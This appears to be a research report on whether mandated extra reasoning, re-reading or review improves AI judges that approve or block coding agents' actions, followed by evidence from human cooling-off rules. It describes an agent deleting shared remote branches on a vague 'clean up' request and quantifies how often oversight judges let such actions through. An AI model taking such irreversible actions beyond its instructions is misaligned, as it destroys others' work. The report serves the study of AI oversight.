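# Do mandated minimum deliberation steps improve automated oversight decisions?

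## What is a minimum deliberation step, and where would an AI judge have one?

A minimum deliberation step is reasoning, review or re-reading that a decision-maker must complete before a verdict counts, however sure they already are. Human institutions have many such rules, and similar ones could apply to the AI models that now decide whether other AI systems may act.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, of what an automated check should block. A user told a coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a programmer's behalf, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a project's version history, stored either locally on the programmer's own machine or remotely on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued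 a command to delete them. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

### The judge, the gate and the two errors

The automated check in this report is an AI judge, a language model instructed to give a verdict, such as whether an answer is right or an action is allowed. It works at an approval gate, where an action waits until a judge approves or blocks it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common layout for such gates. Fixed rules block some actions outright, other rules let low-risk actions through, and the rest go to a human. The layout sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if they are wrong. Deleting a shared branch, for example, is hard to undo and can do a lot of damage.

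In 2026, AI judges began to take over this last position from humans. People had been approving 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI made a similar change in its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within its sandbox, a restricted area where it may work freely. The other 720 went to a separate AI judge, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

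A judge at a gate can make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through an action that the judge should have blocked, such as deleting branches that colleagues still need. A false rejection blocks an action that the judge should have allowed, such as deleting remote branches that the user did want gone. Anthropic's engineers call these false negatives and false positives, respectively, because their judge is looking for danger. A false approval may destroy work, while a false rejection often means one retry or one question to the user.

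The two error rates also have different denominators. The false approval rate is the share of bad actions that the judge approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of good actions that it stops. The 713 approvals out of 720 are therefore weak evidence about either rate. To estimate false approvals, Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases in which an agent oversteps its instructions. The judge denied 90.3% of them, a false approval rate of about one in ten. To estimate false rejections, they used a sample of requests that users had approved. The judge approved 99.1% of these, though user approval is a weak standard if users approve by habit.

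### Who decides when the reasoning stops

Most current models can write out reasoning before they answer. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses on one case, as opposed to the computation used to train it. The usual unit is the token, a word or fragment of a word, which can be converted into money. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of judging in dollars. At the price it used for one small open model, 10,000 output tokens cost a tenth of a cent. Large commercial models cost more, and OpenAI says in its guide to reasoning models that a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

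Operators can use a setting called reasoning effort, which typically runs from low to max, to influence how much a model reasons, but the setting does not fix the amount. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says the model decides on each request whether and how much to reason. *Reasoning*, a page in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models treat effort as a ceiling, so they may produce no reasoning tokens on a prompt that looks easy, even at a high setting. The same page lists newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning an operator cannot switch off, but that guarantees only some reasoning, of no particular length. Anthropic and Google have deprecated their explicit token budgets, and the token limit in OpenAI's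 guide is a maximum.

A judge reviewing the branch deletion normally stops when the model settles on an answer, and in Codex it also starts from a low effort setting. A minimum overrides the model's choice of when to stop. With the main commercial models, an operator who wants a guaranteed minimum would probably have to build it around the model, such as by calling the judge again or rejecting any approval that lacks certain content. Forcing the reasoning to run longer requires control over how the model generates text, which operators have when they run an open model on their own machines.

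### Five forms of the rule

Suppose the judge has just concluded that the branch deletion may go ahead. What the rule makes it do next varies a great deal.

The most literal version is a token minimum. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *s1* as "budget forcing". As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it, when the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software suppresses it and may add the word "Wait", and the model continues from its own text. One experiment there suppressed the marker two, four or six times. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) distinguishes this method, which counts "Waits", from a variant that continues until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens. At the gate, a judge that was ready to approve after 300 tokens would have to continue to, say, 2,000, but nothing would direct the extra 1,700 tokens to the difference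 between local and remote branches.

In reconsideration, the judge looks at the case again with its earlier verdict and reasons in view. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested a version called reflection, in which a model answers, writes feedback on its answer and then revises it. In the branch case, the operator would remind the judge that it approved the deletion and ask whether the request really covered the server. The software determines how much of the first attempt the judge can still see. According to OpenAI's guide, models older than GPT-5.6 receive the earlier messages but, by default, not the earlier private reasoning, while GPT-5.6 models receive both where the reasoning is available. Two gates with the same written rule could therefore run different procedures.

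With fresh readings, the judge is given the user's request and the delete command again, without its first verdict. A model's output is partly random, so separate readings can produce different verdicts, and the gate needs a rule for combining them. It might take the majority of three, or allow the deletion only if all three readings approve. Repetition helps with mistakes the model makes only on some readings, but if it reliably takes "old branches" to include everyone's branches, all three readings will reach the same wrong verdict.

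In a discussion, several judges respond to one another. Kalra and Tang (2025) describe the usual debate format in their paper on *VERDICT*, a software library for building one judge out of many model calls. Two models argue opposite sides for a set number of rounds, often three to five, and another model reads the transcript and decides. One debater would argue that deleting the remote branches falls within "clean up", and the other that the user never mentioned the server. The library also offers a jury, whose members vote without reading each other's responses. A jury is closer to fresh readings than to discussion, although different models may make different mistakes.

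Finally, the rule can require a written review of named evidence. Before approving a deletion, the judge must record whether each branch is local or remote, who else has committed work to it, whether that work exists anywhere else, and which of the user's words authorise deleting it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines this kind of judge in general terms as one that reaches its verdict by running explicit checks, such as retrieving a document or inspecting the state of a workspace, and using the results. Unlike the other forms, a review can give the judge new facts, such as who owns a branch, that it could not learn by reasoning longer about the same transcript.

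*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate close to this form for agents that handle bookings and phone faults. Before an agent changes a record, code checks the facts in the tool records, and a separate model answers fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user asked for the action. The review is compulsory, but the model returns only probabilities, without written reasons. The gate can send a proposed change back at most twice, after which the next proposal goes through unchecked. On telephone troubleshooting, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Results on airline tasks were mixed. The agents also received feedback and a chance to revise, so the gains cannot be credited to the questions alone.

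These forms are not interchangeable, even with the same number of reasoning tokens. Iacobacci and colleagues compared three of them on competition mathematics, using "Wait" to guarantee the minimum. With 24,000 reasoning tokens in total, one small model solved 67% of the problems in a single long attempt, 63% by a majority of three fresh attempts and 60% with reflection. A second model did best with reflection (70%, against 60% for the long attempt), and a third did worst with it. I would not rank the forms on this evidence, because the test has only 30 problems, so each one moves a score by more than three points, and because solving problems differs from judging an action.

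Pure delay, the form most familiar from human life, has no direct machine counterpart. A cooling-off period gives a person time to calm down or ask a friend. A language model does no thinking between calls, so the same transcript an hour later should produce the same spread of verdicts. Waiting can help at a gate if new information arrives in the meantime, such as a message from the user that only the local branches should be deleted, but the benefit then comes from the information rather than the delay.

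### Three questions that evidence often runs together

An experimenter can test whether reasoning helps a judge by running the same model with its reasoning on and off. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) does this for judges that compare two answers, measuring the change in accuracy and how many times more tokens the judge uses when it reasons. Reasoning improved accuracy significantly, especially on material that required reasoning, and larger models had less room to improve.

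Whether more reasoning helps is a separate question, and comparisons between a little reasoning and a lot give more mixed results. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that judges were 96.5% accurate at default effort and 96.4% at low effort on a test of whether answers were correct. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), higher effort mostly helped judges assess agents that operate a computer, but judges sometimes did better with no reasoning than with a little, and one measure generally got worse as effort rose.

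A third question is whether making a judge continue helps when it would have stopped. Experiments that force an exact number of tokens can mislead here, because they make some models continue after they would have finished and cut others off before they finish. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) tested small models choosing bids in auctions. At exactly 768 tokens, six models captured 42–85% of the improvement that a perfect calculator offered over answering without reasoning. Five of them captured 91–100% when they could stop on their own within a limit of 4,096. This gap is not good evidence against a minimum, because four of the models typically stopped after 980 to 1,390 tokens when left alone, so the forced count had mostly cut them short. Khaleti and colleagues call forcing "a measurement device" and treat the unforced run as the one that matters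 for deployment.

*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret "some" and "or", has a cleaner design. It separates reasoning that the experimenters cut off, reasoning that ends naturally and reasoning that they push past its natural end. Only the last of these resembles a minimum. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) similarly tests "controlled" and "natural" overthinking separately. *Budget Internalization* (2026) pushed models past their natural stopping point on mathematics, science and coding questions rather than approval decisions. The largest budget added roughly 2,600 to 2,700 tokens per answer, but accuracy had already levelled off at smaller budgets. No published experiment appears to have imposed a minimum on a live approval gate.

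A minimum also has no effect when the judge would have deliberated longer anyway. For example, a 2,000-token minimum doesn't change a 5,000-token deliberation. The rule affects only quicker verdicts, so its value depends on how many of the judge's errors are among them.

### Why the rule is lopsided

The rule usually applies only before approval. The judge may block the branch deletion at once but must deliberate further before approving it, because a wrong approval can do more harm than a wrong block. Other safeguards also favor blocking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that a mechanical rejection should override an AI approval, "never the reverse".

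If blocks are final and only approvals get a second look, the second look can only turn approvals into blocks. As long as the first look stays the same, even a poor second look cannot increase false approvals or reduce false rejections. For example, tossing a coin after every approval would, on average, prevent half of the bad deletions that the judge had passed, along with half of the good ones. A drop in false approvals is therefore weak evidence of better judgment unless someone also counts the good actions that the gate stopped.

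## What can extra rounds do to a judge's errors, in arithmetic?

Suppose a gate receives 10,000 requests, 200 harmful and 9,800 harmless. Its judge has a false approval rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 5%, so reading each request once, it approves 40 harmful requests and rejects 490 harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured from a real judge.

Suppose the operator now requires three rounds before an approval counts. The effect on the 40 and the 490 depends on how the gate combines the rounds and how often the judge repeats its mistakes. This arithmetic covers only repeated verdicts. Longer reasoning within one reading would change the 20% and the 5% themselves, and only experiments can show by how much.

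### Three fresh readings

The simplest case is three fresh readings with independent errors. Each harmful request then has a 20% chance of approval on every reading, regardless of the other results. If the gate requires unanimous approval, the chance that a harmful request gets through is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, which is about 2 of the 200. But harmless requests also need three approvals. Their chance of getting them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%, so the gate stops 1,398 harmless requests instead of 490.

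Under a majority vote, a request is approved if at least two of the three readings approve it. A harmful request is then approved 10.4% of the time and a harmless one blocked 0.7% of the time, which leaves about 21 false approvals and 71 false rejections. Both errors fall because a wrong verdict now requires at least two mistakes on the same request.

Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with the majority vote, unanimity prevents another 19 false approvals but adds 1,327 false rejections, or about 69 for each additional harmful request it stops. That could be worthwhile if the harmful requests would destroy shared work and a false rejection only means asking the user one question. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this choice, because a gate that approved every request, including the harmful ones, would score 98%, higher than either the majority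 vote (94.7%) or unanimity (86.0%).

### Mistakes the judge makes every time

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) gives a general formula for majority votes. If a judge is wrong less than half the time, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. The proof assumes that separate calls to a model, each starting from an empty context, are independent. Rautenberg and Schippkus tested the formula with a synthetic judge, a program that took the correct label and flipped it at random a quarter of the time. The results over 10,000 runs matched the formula, but they had to because the errors were random by construction, so the match is no evidence about real judges.

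Separate calls keep one reading from influencing the next, but some requests can still be harder to judge than others. A 20% false approval rate could mean that the judge has a 20% chance of approving each of the 200 harmful requests, or that it always approves 40 of them and always blocks the other 160. A single reading gives 40 false approvals on average in both cases, but in the second case all 40 would remain even after a thousand readings. A mistake that the judge makes every time it sees the case is a shared error.

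Real judges probably fall somewhere in between, so suppose half of the 40 false approvals are shared errors. The judge always approves 20 of the harmful requests and approves each of the other 180 one time in nine, which produces the other 20 false approvals. Requiring three unanimous readings removes nearly all the errors in the second group, but the 20 shared errors remain no matter how many rounds are added.

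| Rule | False approvals, all errors independent | False approvals, half of them shared | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 40 | 40 | 490 |
| Two readings, unanimous | 8 | 22 | 956 |
| Three readings, unanimous | 2 | 20 | 1,398 |
| Five readings, unanimous | fewer than 1 | 20 | 2,217 |
| Majority of three | 21 | 26 | 71 |
| Majority of five | 12 | 22 | 11 |

With shared errors, the second reading provides nearly all of the benefit of unanimity. The third prevents 2 more false approvals and adds 442 false rejections. Unanimity over three readings now stops only 6 more harmful requests than a majority of three does, and adds about 224 false rejections for each one, up from 69.

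The table treats the false rejections as independent, which they may not be. If half of them were also shared across readings, requiring all three readings to approve a request would stop about 961 harmless requests rather than 1,398. But a majority vote would stop at least 245, however many readings it used.

Majority voting can also make errors more likely on particular requests, because it favors the judge's more frequent answer, whether right or wrong. If the judge approves a certain harmful request 60% of the time, a majority of three votes approves it 65% of the time, a majority of five approves it 68% of the time, and with enough votes approval is almost certain.

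### How much error survives repetition

The size of the shared part has to be measured, and Buvanesh and colleagues measured something close to it. They had a model write 128 answers to each problem and then score its own answers repeatedly. For any pair of one wrong and one right answer, let p be the probability that the model scores the wrong answer at least as high as the right one. They split this ranking error into p², which they call squared bias, and p(1 − p), which they call variance.

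Two complete runs of the scoring illustrate the split. The chance that both misrank the pair is p², and the chance that only the first does is p(1 − p). A pair that the model always misranks is all bias, while one that it misranks half the time contributes a quarter to each part.

The same split applies to the gate. A second reading would repeat 8 of the judge's 40 false approvals if all errors are independent, and 22 if half are shared (the two-reading figures in the table). An operator could easily compare the judge with these figures by running it twice on harmful requests with known labels and counting how many of its false approvals recur.

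Buvanesh and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, on competition mathematics, programming problems and puzzles. Their main method sorts the answers into random groups of four in each scoring round, then averages the scores over rounds. More rounds made the rankings more consistent but not much more correct. Between 10 and 20 rounds, variance fell by 19–28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. By round 20, bias made up 66–87% of the remaining ranking error. Extrapolating the variance trend to unlimited rounds, they estimate that bias would make up 91–99%. The levelling off itself is visible in the data.

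Bias fell over the first few rounds. When two answers' scores overlap, averaging more scores for each makes the one with the higher average more likely to rank first. This helps if that answer is the right one, but if it is the wrong one, averaging makes the wrong order more likely, just as voting does with the request that the judge approves 60% of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, showed a similar pattern. It made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and then chose among them. With more scoring, its success rate levelled off about nine percentage points below the share of tasks where at least one attempt was right.

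One of their examples shows a shared error. A competition problem asked for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, and a wrong solution assumed that all three were greater than 1. GPT-OSS-20B scored this solution by itself 20 times and gave it a 10 on 19 of them, so repetition did not correct the mistake. When the model scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 on 17 of 20 occasions. In one of those groups, another solution had reached a different answer, and the model found the bad assumption by comparing the two.

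This favours required steps that give the judge new information. A review that looks up who owns a branch could correct an error that three identical readings would repeat. A different judge could also correct it, if the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

The levelling off probably also happens at an approval gate, since it follows from the arithmetic whenever some errors are shared. The percentages don't apply there, because the models were ranking their own answers rather than approving actions, and a gate judge usually sees one proposed action with nothing to compare it to.

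### When the judge can see its first verdict

Multiplying probabilities no longer works for reconsideration, because the judge has its earlier verdict and reasons in view. What matters instead is how often verdicts change. Let a be the judge's accuracy before it reconsiders. Let c be the corrective rate, the share of wrong verdicts that become right, and k the corrupting rate, the share of right verdicts that become wrong. Reconsideration adds (1 − a)c to accuracy and takes away ak, so the change in accuracy is

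(1 − a)c − ak.

For a judge that is right 90% of the time, this is positive only if 0.1c is greater than 0.9k, so the judge must flip wrong verdicts at more than nine times the rate it flips right ones. Suppose it corrects 30% of its wrong verdicts and spoils 5% of its right ones. Out of 10,000 verdicts, it corrects 300 of the 1,000 wrong ones and spoils 450 of the 9,000 right ones, and accuracy falls to 88.5%. The required ratio rises as judges improve, and at 99% accuracy it must exceed 99.

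If a judge with 90% accuracy forgot its first verdict and answered again with independent errors, it would correct 90% of its wrong verdicts and spoil 10% of its right ones, a ratio of nine. The gains and losses would cancel, because its right verdicts outnumber its wrong ones nine to one. Reconsideration therefore raises accuracy only if seeing the first attempt makes the second verdict better than a fresh one.

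According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), starting accuracy stops mattering over many rounds. If c and k stay constant, accuracy moves toward c/(c + k), and each round closes a fraction c + k of the remaining gap. With c at 30% and k at 5%, the limit is 85.7%. A judge that starts at 60% improves toward that limit, but one that starts at 90% loses some accuracy with every compulsory round as it approaches the same limit.

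Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, by asking each model the same questions over five rounds. The curves they predicted from a single round closely fit the later rounds. The models are now old, and they were answering questions rather than judging requests. The formula's constant rates are also a simplification, since a judge that has already corrected its easy mistakes may correct fewer of the rest.

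A rule that reopens only approvals needs a different calculation, because every corrective change stops a harmful request and every corrupting change creates a false rejection. In the worked example, the judge approves 9,350 requests on its first reading, 40 of them wrongly. Its 650 blocks stand, including 490 mistaken ones. If the judge reverses a fraction c of its false approvals and a fraction k of its correct approvals, there are 40(1 − c) false approvals and 490 + 9,310k false rejections after reconsideration. Reversing half of the false approvals and 1% of the correct ones leaves 20 false approvals and 583 false rejections.

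Total errors have risen from 530 to 603. For them to fall, 40c would have to exceed 9,310k, so a wrong approval would have to be more than about 233 times as likely to flip as a right one. The required ratio is this high because 99.6% of the approvals were correct initially.

An operator who reopens only approvals presumably cares more about false approvals than false rejections. If one false approval is as bad as 100 false rejections, wrong approvals need to flip only 2.3 times as often as right ones for reopening to help. If it is as bad as 250, even deciding each reopened approval by coin toss, with no judgment at all, reduces the total harm, because it prevents 20 false approvals and adds 4,655 false rejections.

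### When another round is worth having

A well-known answer to the question of when to stop gathering evidence comes from the Second World War. The standard way to compare two projectile designs was to fire them in pairs a fixed number of times, say 1,000. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, US Navy captain Garret Schuyler objected that this was wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better.

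The statistician Abraham Wald turned this complaint into a method, which he set out in full in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the tester accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other, or takes another observation. The decision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observations so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. The tester stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower limit, set according to the error rates the tester will tolerate. For 5% errors of each kind, the limits are roughly 19 and 1/19. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

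The judge in the example approves 95% of harmless requests and 20% of harmful ones, so each approval from a fresh reading multiplies the odds that a request is harmless by 4.75. Before any reading, those odds are 49 to 1. They rise to about 233 to 1 after one approval, 1,106 to 1 after two and 5,251 to 1 after three.

Whether 233 to 1 is good enough depends on the losses involved. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* assigns a loss to each kind of error and to each further observation. The best policy again has two limits, and the decision-maker stops when another observation would add more loss than it is likely to prevent.

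Suppose again that one false approval is as bad as 100 false rejections, and that the gate requires unanimous approval. With independent errors, the second reading prevents 32 false approvals, equivalent to 3,200 false rejections, and adds 466 false rejections. The third prevents about 6 false approvals, equivalent to 640 false rejections, and adds 442. A fourth would prevent about 1, equivalent to 128, and add 420, so the gate should stop at three readings, or at two if readings are expensive. If half of the false approvals are shared across readings, the third reading prevents only 2, which doesn't justify 442 more false rejections, so the gate should stop at two.

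In that situation, requiring at least two readings improves a gate that would have stopped after one, but requiring at least three worsens a gate that would have stopped after two. More generally, a minimum cannot improve any judge that already stops at the right point, because the best stopping rule is at least as good as any rule that includes a minimum. For such a judge, the forced rounds waste computation at best, and they can also add errors if the gate acts on their verdicts.

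A minimum number of rounds can help a judge that stops too early. QuantEcon simulates a decision-maker that loses 25 for each error and 1.25 for each observation. In 500 trials with the same hypothesis true throughout, it takes 2.82 observations on average and is right 80% of the time. When the loss per observation doubles, it stops sooner and is right less often. A judge whose training or low effort setting favours short answers may behave as if each round carried a larger loss than it does for the operator. A minimum would move it back toward the right stopping point, although a higher effort setting might do so more directly.

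A uniform minimum also brings back some of the waste that Schuyler complained about. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied Wald's approach to repeated yes-or-no verdicts from AI models, with judging the safety of an agent's action as one possible use. They compared the best adaptive policy with the best plan that fixes the number of queries in advance. When each verdict carries very little information and the operator wants very high confidence, the fixed plan uses four times as many queries. It must include enough queries to handle unlucky runs of verdicts, and it uses all of them even on requests that become clear early. A minimum is less restrictive than a fixed plan because the judge can continue beyond it, so the factor of four does not estimate how much a minimum would waste.

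Li and colleagues' model also assumes that verdicts are independent given the truth, so enough queries can produce any level of confidence. Shared errors break this assumption. After three approvals, the odds that a request is harmless are 5,251 to 1 if the verdicts are independent, but about 415 to 1 if half of the false approvals are shared. In that case, a gate that relied on the first figure would be far too confident.

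Wald's test has been tried on AI models, with mixed results. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used it to decide when three debating models could stop, based on a score for how far they agreed. One of the three debaters also gave the score. On grade-school mathematics, the debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average, with 97.0% of answers right. Five compulsory rounds reached 99.0% but took 15 model calls per question rather than about 4. The gap is only about four answers in roughly 200, though it is what one would expect if the test stopped slightly too soon.

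On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the agreement score barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because the models could agree on a wrong answer as readily as on a right one. The debates ran to their eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions and used about twice the resources of five fixed rounds. Their accuracy was 94.2%, against 93.8% for the fixed rounds, a difference that Morandi attributes to noise.

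## Do cooling-off periods make people decide better?

For more than half a century, governments have made people wait before buying guns and given them time to back out of large purchases. Some have also made couples wait before a divorce. Many of these rules took effect on known dates in some places but not others, so researchers can compare people who had to wait with people who did not.

The term "cooling-off period" covers two different rules. A compulsory wait delays a decision's effect, so a couple who file for divorce stay married for another three weeks. A right to cancel lets the decision take effect at once but gives the person a few days to undo it. Only the compulsory wait resembles a minimum deliberation step, because both come before the action. A right to cancel would correspond to a gate that lets the agent act and the judge reverse the action later, which doesn't help when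 the action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a colleague's work.

Researchers can fairly easily measure whether a wait changes people's decisions, but most of these studies have no way to recognise a mistake, so they can't show whether the decisions improve.

### Three weeks before a divorce

Until 2005, most South Korean couples who agreed to divorce could do so within hours of filing or by the next day. In March of that year, the Seoul Family Court began requiring a one-week wait, and in 2006 it extended the wait to three weeks. Other courts followed at different times, and by May 2008, 46 of the country's 54 courts and branches required a wait. A national law then set the wait at three months for couples with minor children and one month for others.

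*Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee, 2010) compared monthly filings and divorces across the 54 courts and branches from 2003 to 2008. When a court introduced a wait, divorces fell by about 4.7% but filings did not change significantly, so some couples evidently filed and then did not divorce. Waits shorter than three weeks had no detectable effect.

Lee concludes that about 4.7% of divorces had been impulsive, and proposes that the cause was projection bias, the tendency to assume that one will go on feeling as one feels now. If the wait had instead reduced divorces by making them more troublesome, filings should also have fallen, but they did not. Couples might also have learned something during the wait, which, like projection bias, would reduce divorces without changing filings. To separate these two explanations, Lee compared the effect across months. It was largest in August, the most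 uncomfortable month of the Korean summer, and absent from November to March. Lee argues that hot weather makes people more impulsive, whereas new information should arrive at the same rate all year. This evidence is weak because the monthly estimates are imprecise. Many courts also shortened the wait for couples who took free counselling, so advice may account for part of the drop in divorces.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Divorces fell by about 11% in the month a court introduced its wait, by about 4% over the next six months and by about 3% after that. The long-run figure of 3% is the safest estimate, because a new wait delays some divorces and the earlier figures therefore include couples who divorced later anyway. The same problem probably inflates Lee's estimate that the national law cut divorces by about 20%, since the data end only six months after a three-month wait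 began.

Even that figure only counts couples who changed course. Lee had no information on how they fared afterwards, so it is unclear whether divorcing would have been a mistake. Some couples may have saved a good marriage, while in others one spouse may have given in to pressure from the other. The national law lets judges shorten or waive the wait in cases such as domestic violence, where staying married longer can do harm.

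### Twenty-four hours in an experiment

In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a prize and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. In a large internet experiment, Schmitz, Roider and Oechssler tested whether a 24-hour wait reduces rejections (*Cooling Off in Negotiations*). Some players bargained over cash and others over tickets in a lottery with several large prizes. Even without the wait, players rejected unfair offers less often when bargaining over tickets than over cash. The wait reduced rejections further in the ticket group but made no difference in the cash group. According to the working-paper version, *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, the lottery was meant to imitate high stakes, and the difference between the two groups was especially large among people with lower cognitive ability.

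So the same wait changed behaviour under one form of payment but not the other. Whether it improved decisions depends on what the players wanted. Rejecting an offer costs money, but that is a mistake only if the player cares about nothing else. A cash player who still rejects an insulting offer a day later may think punishing unfairness is worth the lost money.

*First Impressions or Good Endings?*, a 2024 Duke University study by Sinclair and colleagues, comes closer to measuring error because the right answer was known. Neuroscience News describes the study in *"Sleeping on It" Helps With Rational Decision Making*. Across nine online studies, 569 participants looked through boxes of second-hand goods for an imaginary garage sale. Each box held 20 items and had the same total value, but the valuable items could be at the top, in the middle, at the bottom or mixed in with the rest.

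Participants who judged the boxes straight away preferred those with the valuable items on top and overestimated their worth by about 10%. Participants who first judged them the next day did not favour these boxes over those with the valuables clustered in the middle or at the end. The boxes were equal in value, so nobody lost money by preferring one to another. The study shows that a delay removed a bias, but not that it prevented a costly choice.

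The night's delay helped only people who had not yet judged the boxes. Those who evaluated them soon after opening them continued to prefer the ones that started well. If AI judges behave the same way, a minimum deliberation step would help more before the judge reaches a decision than after it has decided to approve. But this result is about human memory, so it is weak evidence about AI judges.

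### A few days before a gun

The largest body of evidence comes from gun laws, where researchers measure deaths rather than just changes in behaviour. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in American handgun waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. Forty-four states, counting the District of Columbia, had a wait at some point, typically of two to seven days. Luca and colleagues compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change elsewhere. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17% and gun suicides by 7–11%. The suicide result did not hold when they allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state.

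States may adopt a waiting period when violence is already changing for other reasons, so Luca and colleagues turned to the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from 1994 to 1998, whether or not they wanted it. The estimate for gun homicides was again 17%. But the law also introduced background checks, and the two effects are hard to separate fully, even with statistical adjustment.

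Later studies mostly support a reduction in suicides but cast doubt on the size of the homicide effect. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, used changes in the existence and length of purchase delays and found no significant change in homicides. Koenig and Schindler (2023), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, examined a nationwide six-month surge in gun demand in 2012 and 2013. Handgun sales rose less in states with purchase delays, and homicide rates there were about 2% lower relative to other states. Koenig and Schindler report that the difference lay mainly in impulsive assaults.

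Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimated the effects of ten gun policies together, using data on deaths up to 2019. Their range for the effect on gun homicides excludes a 17% reduction. Their method starts by assuming that a single law is as likely to raise deaths as to lower them and unlikely to change them by more than about 20%, which pulls large estimates toward zero.

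Arnold and Priestley (2025), reported in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found that waiting periods for gun purchases lowered suicide rates most in counties at least 50 miles from a state border, presumably because people who live near a state without a wait can buy a gun there. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found larger reductions where the wait was longer.

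| Study | Gun suicides | Homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 7–11% fewer | 17% fewer (gun homicides) |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2–5% fewer | no significant change |
| Koenig and Schindler | – | about 2% fewer |
| Schell and colleagues | 2% fewer (range: 9% fewer to 6% more) | 1% fewer gun homicides (range: 13% fewer to 14% more) |
| Arnold and Priestley | about 5% fewer | – |
| Hadah and colleagues | 12% fewer | – |

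The fifth edition of RAND's gun policy review (2026) draws on 207 studies. RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce gun homicides (Napoletano, 2026, *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*).

Waiting periods therefore probably reduce suicides modestly, but the largest estimate deserves some caution. Hadah and colleagues found that when states repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% and suicides without a gun rose by 12.6%. There is no obvious reason a waiting period for guns would prevent suicides by other methods, so something else was probably changing in those states at the same time.

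Deaths are a much better measure of harm than divorces, but they cover only the harm that a wait prevents, not the harm it could cause by leaving someone without a gun they needed for protection. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) notes that researchers have mostly studied violence and have far less evidence on defensive use. In terms of an approval gate, researchers have estimated the false approvals that a wait prevents but know little about the false rejections it causes.

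A waiting period for gun purchases can also save lives without improving anyone's judgment. Luca and colleagues suggest that the delay may outlast a person's anger or despair, or that the opportunity for violence may have passed before the buyer gets the gun. In the second case, the buyer may still be as angry as before.

### A right to cancel afterwards

American law lets buyers cancel many contracts, including most door-to-door sales, usually within three days. This is meant to let them reconsider once the salesperson has left. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses that must offer this right and found that buyers rarely use it. Of the sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right in conversation.

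A low cancellation rate could mean that most buyers are happy with what they bought. It could also mean that many overlook the written notice or don't take it in, as the gap between the two groups of sellers suggests. But sellers chose whether to mention the right to cancel, and those who did may have differed in other ways. The figures also come from sellers' recollections. Sovern did not measure whether the buyers who kept their purchases were right to do so.

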